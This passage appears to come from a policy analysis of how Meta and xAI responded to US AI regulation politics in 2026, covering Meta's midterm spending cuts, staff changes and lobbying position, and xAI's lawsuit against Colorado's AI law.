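Meta saw the same Senate vote, reaction to Mythos and election as its competitors, and had a breakout of its own. It changed its spending and its staff. By mid-October it had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had committed to the midterms (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). Joel Kaplan, its Republican policy chief, then announced his departure (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*). Soon afterward Meta hired executives with ties to both parties (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta hires bipartisan political team*).

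None of these reports mentions a change in what Meta wants from regulators. The expected change of power in Washington seems to have affected who speaks for Meta more than what they ask for. So uncertainty and incidents can't be enough on their own to change a company's position.

Meta's advertising income, many years as a public company and history of releasing open models may explain this. Meta would probably lose more than OpenAI or Anthropic from strict laws on frontier AI, and gain less from supporting such laws.

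xAI had even less reason to change, because its approach was working. Akerman, a law firm, attributes Colorado's repeal of its AI law partly to xAI's lawsuit. A company that can get a law repealed by suing doesn't need to work out which kind of law it could accept.

It is also possible that Meta has changed its position in private. Its Massachusetts lobbying filings for late 2026 should show whether it opposed the outside evaluations, supported them or stayed neutral.
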